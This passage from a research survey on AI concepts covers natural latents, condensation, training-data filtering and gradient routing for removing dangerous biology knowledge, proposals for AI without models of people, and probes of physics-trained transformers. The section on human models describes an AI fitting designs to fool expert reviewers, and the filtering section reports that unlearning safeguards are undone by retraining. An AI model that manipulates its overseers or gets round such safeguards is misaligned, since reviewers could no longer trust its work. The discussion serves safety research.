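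These calculations allow the latent variable to remain partly random given the observations, as the coin's exact bias does given the flips. The stricter guarantee applies to variables that the observations nearly determine. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a good natural latent of the first kind exists, a good one of the second kind does too, but they later added that the proof had a fatal flaw. *$500 Bounty Problem* offers a prize for settling the question, and *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* claims an answer only for normal distributions.

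The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is more fragile than the other conditions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by the theory's developers, gives a counterexample. A cable takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. If the cable works, the output equals the input, so the natural latent is the million-bit message. If it is broken, the output is unrelated to the input, so the natural latent is empty. Alice is nearly certain that the cable works, and Bob is nearly certain that it is broken, but each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

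The two agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler measure that de Blanc used, but their natural latents differ by a million bits. Just 50 bits of evidence, as much as the results of 50 fair coin tosses, would move one agent to the other's view.

Commenters on the post question whether this is a fault. They point out that a short scientific paper can persuade researchers to model the brain in an entirely different way, and nobody thinks the researchers should resist. People who take two incompatible theories seriously also keep both sets of concepts and weigh them instead of blending them. Both replies seem right about good reasoning, but they don't help designers who want to lock an ontology. An agent that always used natural latents could still undergo an ontological shift after modest evidence. The developers later found a way to choose latent variables so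 that the mismatch between two agents is bounded, though they call the bound mediocre.

### Temperature, paperclips and persons

Temperature meets the conditions well in a gas at equilibrium. Any moderately sized chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and chaotic motion makes the details of separate chunks nearly independent once we know the temperature. Temperature doesn't meet the conditions in a room with a heater in one corner, because it varies from chunk to chunk.

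An individual paperclip is also a fairly good natural latent. Photographs taken a minute apart both show its size, its bends and its place on the desk, because steel keeps its shape. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a biased die suggests a different argument for the kind *paperclip*. The first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent between them. Similarly, two large boxes of paperclips would each show what paperclips are typically like, and learners who had seen different boxes would agree on this.

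But knowing what is typical of paperclips doesn't settle whether a straightened paperclip still counts, or a hairpin used to hold papers together. An agent that makes as many paperclips as possible will look for such borderline cases. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* objects that the theory lumps together particular objects and general concepts such as "tree". The paperclip example supports this objection, because a maximizer needs the general concept and the theory does better with particular objects.

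People are harder still. A person's body qualifies in much the same way as a paperclip, and her friends can learn something of her character from any few weeks with her. But different weeks of her life are also connected by her memories, debts, illnesses and plans. A summary that explains all of these connections will include things that a single week doesn't show, so any summary that can be recovered from one week will leave some of them unexplained. For example, a grief she never mentions may leave hardly any trace in what other people see. A comment on *Natural Latents* raises the general difficulty that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

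The same comment suggests a use for the theorem when its conditions hold. Only the human's variable has to be redundant, and the AI's need only be a mediator, so an AI could gather observations that people never see, and people could in principle work out the variable they care about from the AI's variable. This resembles ARC's hope of learning about the jewel from the system that watches it, except that a thief who fools the camera has already broken the redundancy. In his reply, Wentworth warns that new observations could also upset the agreement in predictions.

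The commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* who objected to grouping objects with general concepts also thinks that concepts such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness depend on how human minds work and may be unnatural for an AI. No experiment backs this opinion, and the theorem partly answers it. If an audience's laughter and a later review both reveal what people found funny, any model that explains the connection must include that information, whether or not it has a sense of humour. The doubt seems more justified for what people would value after long reflection, since no ordinary observation reveals that.

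Wentworth and Lorell regard natural latents as an unfinished theory of concepts, and by the end of 2025 they were working mainly on finding the next step. According to the *Update*, the existing theory shows what information has to pass between parts of the world, but explains much less about how a mind should represent that information or how to find the laws that connect high-level variables.

### Eisenstat's condensation

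The mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) is about how to divide information into separate concepts. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk looks up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. The clerk has to fetch every notebook with a tag for any of the visitor's questions, and the only quantity to minimize is the amount of text fetched.

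Suppose that explaining fluid mechanics takes 10 pages plus 30 on differential equations, and explaining population growth takes 10 different pages plus the same 30. With one self-contained notebook for each subject, a visitor who asks about both needs 80 pages. With everything in one notebook, every visitor needs 50. With a separate notebook on differential equations that has both tags, a visitor needs 40 pages for one subject and 50 for both, which is the least possible in each case. Ordinary compression minimizes only the length of the whole collection, so the single notebook is good enough. Condensation also minimizes the pages needed for each question, so it is better to put the shared idea in its own notebook.

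In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. For any set of questions, the score is the sum of the entropies of the latent variables that contribute to the answers, each conditioned on the more general ones above it. The score is never lower than the entropy of the answers. A condensation is *perfect* if its score equals that entropy for every set of questions.

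Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of condensation* that any two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond. The latent variable for a set of questions, together with all the more general ones above it, determines the corresponding bundle of latent variables in the other condensation, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang also prove that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case, in which a single latent variable carries everything the observations share.

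Condensation can also settle the robot's choice in one step. Suppose the questions are what the photograph, the shadow and the paint chip look like. If the latent variables are shape and colour, the shadow needs one bit, the chip needs one bit and the photograph needs two, which is perfect. If they are shape and match, the robot needs both variables to work out the chip's colour, so it fetches two bits when one would be enough.

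This result depends on the questions, however. Suppose we drop the photograph and add a lamp that lights up only for red round objects and blue square ones. Any two of the shadow, the chip and the lamp determine the third, so the three answers together contain two bits. But no two of them share any information, so each needs its own one-bit notebook, and fetching all three means reading three bits. No perfect condensation exists, and colour no longer has an advantage over match. As with Goodman's green and grue, whether one concept has an advantage over another depends on the instruments and questions an agent starts with.

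Gillen and Chiang's more realistic example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. A model with variables for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the clusters' common shape scores well for most sets of points. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones describes all 36 points just as well but scores very badly for most smaller sets. The first model can't quite be perfect, because one point only roughly locates its cluster's centre.

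Demski notes that condensation doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial, though the results depend on it. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, develops conditions that allow small errors. In his own examples, each observation is a sum of rolls of dice with unknown biases, and he asks for less contrived ones. He also expects trouble with ordinary visual scenes. A variable for a tree and one for its branch are so close in scale that the theorem may not be able to separate them, and there are reasons to think that the colours at the points of a scene won't meet the conditions. Agents would encounter paperclips and people mostly in scenes like these, so the theory doesn't yet cover the concepts that designers want to load.

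### What labels, interventions and other data can settle

Designers can help a learner converge on the right variables by supplying extra information, most directly in the form of labels. If somebody marks each photograph "red" or "blue" and the learner has to predict the mark, its model must contain whatever determines colour. This requires a person who can recognise the concept, and examples varied enough to distinguish it from other concepts that would otherwise fit the same labels.

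Designers can sometimes avoid labelling the concept if they know something else about each example. Suppose every picture of a paperclip comes with the name of the factory that made it, and the designers assume that length and thickness are independent within each factory. In factory A, both have a variance of 1. In factory B, length has a variance of 4 and thickness still has a variance of 1. The mixed variables w₁ and w₂ are independent in factory A, but in factory B they have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are not independent there. Turning the axes by an angle θ gives a covariance in factory B of size 3 × sin θ × cos θ, which is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Those turns just swap the two variables or reverse their signs.

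The factory's name, an *auxiliary variable*, therefore rules out infinitely many rival models without anyone measuring a paperclip. Somebody still has to look at the two remaining variables to see which is length. The argument also covers only rotations. A learner could reverse the sign of the thickness variable whenever length is above average, and the result would still be independent of length in both factories. To exclude this, the designers must assume that the latent variables never jump when the paperclip changes slightly. Most guarantees of this kind hold only for a particular family of models, and designers can't easily check whether the world fits that family.

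An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one thing. If a worker reshapes a red object without changing its colour, only one variable changes in the shape-and-colour model, but both change in the shape-and-match model. A learner that knows each intervention affects a single latent variable will reject the second model. Changing the object's colour wouldn't help, because that changes one variable in either model. The designers have to choose the right intervention and be sure it changed nothing else. This is feasible for objects on a conveyor belt but much harder for a person's beliefs, which nobody can alter one at a time.

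Ordinary text may already provide some of this help. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) treats text as the product of hidden concepts c and studies a network that learns to predict the next word. If the data are diverse enough, the network's representation of an input x is approximately A × log p(c | x) + b, where log p(c | x) is a list of the logarithms of each concept's probability given the input, A is a matrix and b is a list of constants. A simple probe could then read every concept's probability from the representation. But the theorem doesn't determine A, which mixes the concepts together, so researchers still need labelled examples to find the concept they want. The theorem also assumes that hidden concepts generate the text, and it can't show that they are the concepts people would name.

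## Experiments that leave a subject out of a model's training

The simplest way to restrict an agent's ontology is to train it on data that omit the unwanted domain. Researchers have tried this with language models, mainly to keep them from learning dangerous technical facts. Some alignment researchers would like to go further and build a machine that is very good at science but has no concept of people.

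### The case for machines that don't understand people

The physics-only agent in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* is one such machine. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes another, an AI that understands material objects and technology but models minds only in ways its designers have approved. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing people's inner mental states. Arbital's two main reasons for wanting one are that it would be worse at manipulating people, like the physics-only agent, and less likely to simulate a person in so much detail that the simulation was itself conscious. If it also never modelled distant superintelligences, Christiano's hack wouldn't work on it. A related proposal, STEM AI, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics,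 and inspect its internal workings to check that it thinks about nothing else.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an AI's work would be easier to check if the AI knew nothing about people. Suppose a city asks an AI to design a transit system, and the experts who review the design can see only whether it looks good. If the AI knows nothing about people, it can't have designed the system to look good to them, so the design's appearance is fairly strong evidence of its quality. An AI with a detailed model of what people approve of may have fitted the design to the reviewers, which makes its appearance weaker evidence.

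To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and the experts approve every good design and 5% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%. If the AI has learned which flaws the experts overlook, and they approve 60% of its bad designs, the chance falls to 62.5%, even though the experts are just as careful. The comparison assumes that an AI without a model of people produces good designs just as often, which may not be true.

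Leaving human models out doesn't entirely remove the problem. If the experts keep rejecting designs and the engineers keep rebuilding the AI until a design passes, the process favours designs that fool the experts. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure, because it operates only when the engineers rebuild the system, not throughout the system's own search for a design.

They also expect human models to make the effects of programming mistakes worse. If engineers accidentally reverse the sign of an AI's goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences will work against those preferences. An AI that accurately represents what people value also gives hostile outsiders something to threaten.

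Garrabrant later added a reason based on the difficulty of interpreting a network's internal workings. In a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), he suggests that twenty years of work might let people tell whether a machine is thinking about physics or about humans. He sees no hope of telling whether a machine models humans to manipulate them or for legitimate reasons. If a machine weren't supposed to model people at all, inspectors would only have to check whether it does.

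### What such a machine couldn't be asked to do

Since an agent without a concept of people can't aim to avoid harming them, its designers have to state every safeguard in other terms. For example, an engineer who wants it to design a dam without flooding anyone's home has to translate "home" into physical terms, perhaps as a list of coordinates to keep dry. Such a list wouldn't protect a family camping by the river. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that explicit objectives usually leave out something people care about, and that it is hard to see how to turn a vague task into a correct objective without modelling the people who want it done.

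They mention safeguards that don't need to refer to people, such as limits on an agent's side effects, reliable ways to interrupt it, and physical confinement. But they add that limits on side effects make most sense for agents that act directly in the world, and those agents will probably need to model people anyway. They also don't think that giving people access to a powerful theorem prover would by itself produce a good future.

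STEM AI also couldn't help with research on aligning AI with human interests, because its safety depends on its not thinking about people. It might speed up the technology for building more powerful AI without making that AI any safer. It might also build another AI that wasn't confined to science.

Arbital admits that the restriction is very severe and rules out many obvious ways to teach an AI what its users want. It is also hard to enforce, because the designers would need to notice whenever the AI was modelling a human, including when it modelled something that humans had partly affected. Humans have affected most of what an agent would encounter on the surface of the earth. Distant aliens would be much easier to exclude, because nothing we can see depends on them.

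In the conversation with Garrabrant, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that keeping a system ignorant of people conflicts with having people oversee it. A physics system may learn little about humans if they judge only its results, but it would learn about how they think if they also judged its reasoning. Shah guesses that judging the reasoning would give the system ten times as much information about humans, a figure he admits is made up, but would hardly change what a marketing system learned. Garrabrant largely accepts this, but thinks limiting what systems learn about people is neglected enough to deserve more work. Shah would like AI to do more physics and less marketing, but doubts that a plan with very little human modelling can succeed.

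A commenter on Arbital's article argues that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of ability for safety, and that something must already be deeply wrong with an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people. The objection seems right if restriction is the only safeguard. It is less convincing if restriction is an extra precaution, because the argument about reviewing designs applies to any machine whose goals people can't fully verify.

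### Filtering the training text

The largest of these experiments removed a subject much narrower than people. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about an area of biology that someone could misuse, as a safeguard for *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and modify. Their models had 6.9 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and were trained on 550 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

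The filter first used a keyword search to keep every document that contained fewer than two terms from a prepared list, more than 90% of the total. The stronger version of the filter discarded the rest, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialised collection used in the last stage of training. The weaker version treated the pretraining documents the same way, but in the last-stage collection it ran a small classifier on the documents with two or more listed terms and kept the roughly half that passed. The keyword search and classifier together used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

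Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On the public test for this subject, which has four options per question, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also presented each answer separately and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. By this measure, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

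The alternative to filtering is *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after it has been trained. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations whenever the unwanted subject comes up. Circuit breaking worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions, but further training quickly undid it, even when the new text was encyclopedia articles about other subjects. Training on the same articles did not teach the filtered models the unwanted subject. This suggests that circuit breaking had blocked access to knowledge that was still in the model's parameters.

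The filtered models also resisted deliberate attempts to teach them the subject through up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much training in absolute terms. They suspect that an attacker's main obstacle would be finding enough good text, since the research collection they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

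Filtering did not stop models from using information in their prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models performed well. Models with circuit breaking mostly couldn't use the passage, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and such a passage.

Other researchers have filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, with less success. Their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but works badly for general tendencies, which a model can learn from almost any part of it. The concept of a person looks much more like a general tendency than like precise knowledge.

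### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of the unwanted documents, more than half of the documents it flags are false positives. The paper's alternative lets the model learn the unwanted subject but stores what it learns in parameters that engineers can later delete.

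Shilov and colleagues developed an idea from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), a method for controlling which training examples can change which of a network's parameters. After each example, training calculates a *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error. Ordinary training then replaces each parameter w with w − η × g, where g is its gradient and η is a small step size. In their version, the new value is w − η × m × g, where m is 0 if the example must not affect that parameter and 1 if it may. The original version blocks the gradient calculation partway through the network, which also disturbs the gradients of parameters that the engineers didn't mean to affect.

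Shilov and colleagues reserve a small set of parameters for the unwanted subject. Text that is clearly about the subject changes only these parameters. When the text is clearly about something else, they switch the reserved parameters off so that the network learns to work without them. Text that they aren't sure about trains the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

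This can work even when much of the unwanted text has no label, through what Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once the reserved parameters have learned something about the subject, they also help the network predict the unlabelled text, so there is less error for the other parameters to correct. In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues confined the learning from each prediction of the word "California" to a single position in the activations of several layers. After training, that position was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not confined the learning from those words.

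In another experiment, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories and tried to remove the subject of trees, forests and woodlands, which about a fifth of the stories mentioned. When they labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of the unwanted stories. When they labelled all of them, filtering held up best against retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this damage grew as they routed more stories.

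The damage was clearer in a larger test, which used a 0.7-billion-parameter model and another area of biology. Deleting the reserved parameters hurt predictions of ordinary text even more than predictions of text on the removed subject. Cloud and colleagues then repaired the model with a little ordinary text and retrained it on two documents about the subject. Compared with before the deletion, the retrained model typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on text about the subject, and 3% less on ordinary text. So the method removed something specific to the subject, but much less than it seemed to from the first figures.

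Shilov and colleagues obtained better results when they removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, their model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to match an ordinary model at biology. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts the internal representations of a subject after training, needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. Their model needed 92 million, the same as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science articles. Their method slowed training on other subjects by about 6%.

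In a separate test, they removed Spanish from models that had learned from stories in English and Spanish. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the ordinary parameters as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

These experiments mostly measure what a model can answer or predict about a subject, which doesn't show whether it lacks the concepts. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions from a passage, which they could hardly have done without concepts for understanding it. This suggests that filtering removed facts and left most of the relevant concepts in place. The test isn't conclusive, because O'Brien and colleagues wrote the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them with the passage at hand, and a model might sometimes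 succeed by matching words.

One of their failed experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained models on false versions of the unwanted text, expecting this to increase the models' ignorance, but scores on the subject often went up. They suspect that the false text helped the models guess the answers by making them more familiar with the concepts of biology, since text can teach a concept even if everything it says about the concept is wrong.

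An experimenter could test whether the model trained without tree stories lacks the concept of a tree by introducing a new word. The prompt might explain that a *talu* is a tall plant with a thick wooden stem, and that birds build nests in it, then ask what happens to the nests if somebody saws through the stem, which the explanation doesn't say. If the model answers as well as it does for other new words, it was missing only a name and some facts, and it can build the concept from parts it already has. If it can repeat the explanation but can't draw consequences from it, though it easily does so for other new words, it is missing something more basic.

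The speed of retraining could also help show whether a model lacks a concept or only facts. A model that lacks only facts has to learn each one separately, while a model that lacks the concept should learn the first facts slowly and later ones faster. An experimenter could retrain a model on half of a subject and test it on the other half. The token counts above don't distinguish the two cases, because they measure only how much text a model needs to reach a certain level.

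A version of the new-word test for people would describe a machine that records where objects are and goes to the recorded places to fetch them. Someone moves an object without updating the record. A model that predicts the machine will go to the wrong place already has something close to the concept of a false belief. Any system that is good at engineering needs to make this sort of prediction, because thermostats, databases and guided missiles all act on information that can be wrong. A model that had learned about science but not people would therefore have many parts of the concept of a person.

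Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits and then rebuild them. When they trained it on only half of the digits, 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, its compressed codes still contained enough information to rebuild the other half accurately. This isn't very surprising, since the strokes in a 7 also appear in other digits. But it means that a network may still represent a thing when its training data include no examples of it, if the data contain the same parts.

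They did separate the digits with gradient routing. They trained a network on all ten digits, sent the learning from 0 to 4 to one half of the code and the learning from 5 to 9 to the other, and penalized large values in the code. A second network could then rebuild 5 to 9 from their half, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same blur every time. This is good evidence that they removed a representation as well as some facts, although for a very simple kind of object.

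It would be much harder to leave people out of a model's training than trees. Trees appeared in a fifth of the children's stories, but people, or animals that behave like people, appear in nearly all of them. Filtering out text that involves wanting, believing or fearing would leave hardly any ordinary text. Gradient routing would have a similar problem, because most of what the network learned would go into the parameters that engineers planned to delete.

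### Text from before a cut-off date

A language model trained only on text from before a certain date lacks concepts that nobody had invented by then, so experimenters could use it to test whether a model will invent a concept missing from its data. In 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden reported that a few of the alpha particles they fired at thin metal bounced back. Two years later, Ernest Rutherford explained this by proposing that atoms have a small, dense nucleus. An experimenter could train a model on text from before 1909, describe the result in its prompt, and ask what structure of matter would produce it. A model that proposed the nucleus and calculated how many particles should bounce off at each angle would have gone well beyond its training text.

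The experimenter would need to remove misdated documents and modern prefaces to old books, which could give the answer away. The prompt could also be a hint, since only someone who knows later physics would pick out this experiment. It should therefore include other results that turned out not to matter. Even correctly dated text might contain most of the idea. The Japanese physicist Hantaro Nagaoka had suggested in 1904 that an atom has a heavy centre with electrons circling it, so a successful model might have been choosing between existing theories.

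Failure would be hard to interpret too. Much less text survives from before 1909 than from after, and a model trained on less text is generally less capable. The experimenter should therefore check that the model can solve puzzles of similar difficulty whose answers people knew in 1908. If it solved those but never came up with the idea of the nucleus, this would be some evidence that models of its kind don't easily invent new physical concepts.

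The result would matter for locking as well as restriction, because an agent that invents the concept of the nucleus when it reads about an experiment can change its ontology during use, even if its parameters stay fixed. But no cut-off date can produce a model without the concept of a person, because people wrote the text from every period, and most of it is about people.

### Whether scientific text gives people away

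Training a model only on scientific text would not leave people out completely, even if the text included no medicine, psychology or authors' names. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even tasks that seem unrelated to people carry some information about the people who set them. A transit system has to suit human passengers, and abstract puzzles reflect their designers' interests. Scientific text would contain plenty of such traces. Engineering standards fix the height of steps and door handles, and published results bunch just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance, partly because researchers want to publish and journals prefer positive findings.

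To predict this text well, a model has to learn the patterns but not why they exist. It could treat the bunching as a fact about numbers, without representing what anybody wanted. The theorem about redundant variables doesn't settle whether the model learns the reasons, because a model can contain information about an author without being able to use it to predict or manipulate her.

The experiments give only indirect evidence about such inferences. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still trained on a great deal of other science, but on the stricter test they didn't infer the missing facts well enough to beat chance. Models of this size apparently can't recover many precise facts from scattered hints. The results with digits suggest that general structure is easier to recover. Cloud and colleagues also warn that a network might learn enough about a dangerous specialty from general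 biology even if engineers removed all the specialist text, but they didn't test this.

The concept of a person seems closer to general structure than to a precise fact. The same pattern, something that uses the information it has to get what it wants, would help explain the door handles, the published results and the choice of what to study. The concept is therefore probably harder to keep out of a model that learns from scientific text than a narrow set of facts, and a larger model would probably need fewer traces to find the pattern. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest avoiding human text and video altogether and training an AI in a computer-generated virtual world. The programmers' interests would still affect what that world contained, but it would have far fewer human traces than a library of scientific papers.

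## Experiments with models trained only on physics

An agent whose ontology excludes people may still not have the ontology of physics. Del Rivo's physics-only agent is supposed to model the world in terms of masses, forces and the other things physicists believe in, but a learner trained only on physical data might predict that data in other terms. Researchers can test this fairly easily, because they can simulate as much data as they like and they know which laws produced it.

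### Angles and pendulums

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt, a network called SciNet that is modelled on the way physicists reason. One part compresses observations into a few numbers, and another makes predictions from those numbers alone. *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) describes a test in which SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them at later times. Its errors were below 0.4%, and the two numbers it stored were the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. It had apparently replaced an Earth-centred description with a Sun-centred one, as Copernicus did.

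The design helped the network a good deal. According to *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), which repeats the test with another network, Iten and colleagues assumed that the hidden quantities change at a constant rate. If the orbits are circles, Earth moves around the Sun by about 0.99 degrees a day and Mars by about 0.52. The direction of Mars from Earth doesn't change steadily and sometimes reverses, so the assumption rules out the Earth-centred description. But it doesn't single out the two Sun-centred angles, because their sum and difference also grow steadily, by 1.51 and 0.46 degrees a day. The network in the repeated test did store mixtures of the two angles.

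In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021 preprint), Chen and colleagues used videos of physical systems, including a double pendulum, which is a pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists describe its state with four variables, an angle and a speed of rotation for each arm. The method first estimates a system's *intrinsic dimension*, the smallest number of independent variables needed to fully describe its state. A common way to estimate a dimension is to count the data points within a certain distance of a typical point, then see how the count changes with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the count if the data lie along a curve, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 16 if they fill four dimensions.

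*Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) estimates 3.52 variables for the double pendulum with the earlier method and 4.02 with its own. For an elastic pendulum, which has six variables, the estimates are 4.46 and 6.00. Even with a correct count, we don't know which variables the network uses, because mixtures of them work just as well, as with the paperclip's length and thickness. The paper acknowledges that its variables don't directly correspond to the standard ones. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports that the learned variables are highly disorganised without added constraints, and that imposing smoothness during training makes them smoother.

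### A transformer that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler discovered that the planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions, but he couldn't explain the ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them with a force, F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler could also acquire Newton's concepts.

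They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network used for language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

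### The inductive-bias probe

A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to generalize in one way when its data allow several, as people generalize to "green" rather than "grue". The *inductive-bias probe* of Vafa and colleagues trains the network on a new task and examines how it generalizes, rather than reading its activations. If the network models the world in terms of certain states, it should treat two inputs alike whenever they describe the same state.

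One of the researchers' simpler cases, a corridor of five cells, illustrates the procedure. The network has learned to predict sequences of moves (left, right or stay) that start at the left end. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to the second cell. The researchers give each cell a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences. They record how this copy labels other sequences, then repeat the process with new random labels until they have 100 copies.

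The first score measures how consistently the copies give the same label to sequences that end in the same cell. The second measures how well they distinguish sequences that end in different cells. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks were more likely to confuse cells that allow the same moves, such as the three middle cells. This is understandable, since the legal next moves depend only on whether the agent is at an end.

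For orbits, the state consists of six numbers: two for the planet's position relative to its sun, two for its relative velocity, and the two masses. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with a different weighted sum of these numbers as the target, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. They then took pairs of new inputs and measured how much the copies' predictions differed between the two inputs. They did the same with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the six numbers directly. If the transformer generalized from Newton's variables, its predictions would be close together for the same pairs as the oracle's. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

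The comparison is a little unfair. Gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally, so when the sun barely moves, a planet's path contains almost no information about the planet's mass, and even Newton couldn't have worked out all six numbers. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses can be worked out from the bodies' motion around their common centre. The results were still poor, even though they made the test easier by giving the network two labelled points from every test orbit.

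### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the orbit transformer had learned force. They fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces on the eight planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated solar systems and used *symbolic regression* to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on neither the distance nor the sun's mass.

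For the bodies of comparable mass, the formula was m₁ / eʳ. Increasing r from 10 to 20 reduces the force to a quarter under Newton's law, but to about one part in 22,000 under this formula. The search seems sound, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to an oracle's predictions.

In a smaller experiment, Vafa's team gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three advanced language models of the time, 450 positions from an orbit and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt referred to the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. Yet these models had learned from a great deal of text about gravity and almost certainly had the concept of force. A model can evidently have a concept and fail to apply it, so failing the inductive-bias probe doesn't prove that the concept is missing.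 Vafa also limits his claim in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, where he explains that the team was asking whether models had so far moved from good predictions to world models, not whether they could.

### Reading forces without retraining the network

Fine-tuning changes the network that researchers are trying to examine. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this destroyed the representation of physics that Vafa and colleagues were looking for. Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment but left the transformer unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its activations. On 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. Full fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.05. A linear probe on the raw coordinates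 reached 0.45, so the transformer's processing accounted for much of the first probe's accuracy.

They found that speed and distance had become harder to read from the neurons that fine-tuning altered most, while mass had not. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. This is a plausible explanation for the poor force predictions in our solar system. It explains the five strange formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues got those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems whose stars had many different masses.

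Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. The networks predicted a simulation of exploding stars badly, and the linear probe correctly found almost no physics in them, with a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.71, because the network learned the answer during the fine-tuning itself.

When Internò and colleagues searched for a formula in the linear probe's output, they found 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on the distance and the star's mass. This is only part of Newton's law, in which the masses multiply 1/r². A successful probe also doesn't show that the transformer uses force to predict orbits. If the transformer did represent force, a short period of further training was enough to damage the representation, which is a problem for anyone who wants to lock an ontology.

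Researchers can test whether a network uses a quantity by altering it in the activations and checking whether the predictions change as they should. *Physics Steering* (2025) applies this method to Walrus, a large model trained on physical simulations, by adding activation patterns associated with particular phenomena while the model runs. A summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and fundamental physics based at MIT, describes work that used correlational and causal tests on transformers trained on oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. The work concluded that these networks compute a *matrix exponential*, which for a spring is a table of four numbers used to calculate later position and velocity from the current ones. So a network trained only on physics can learn a method that physicists use, at least for a very simple system.

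### Choosing between Kepler and Newton

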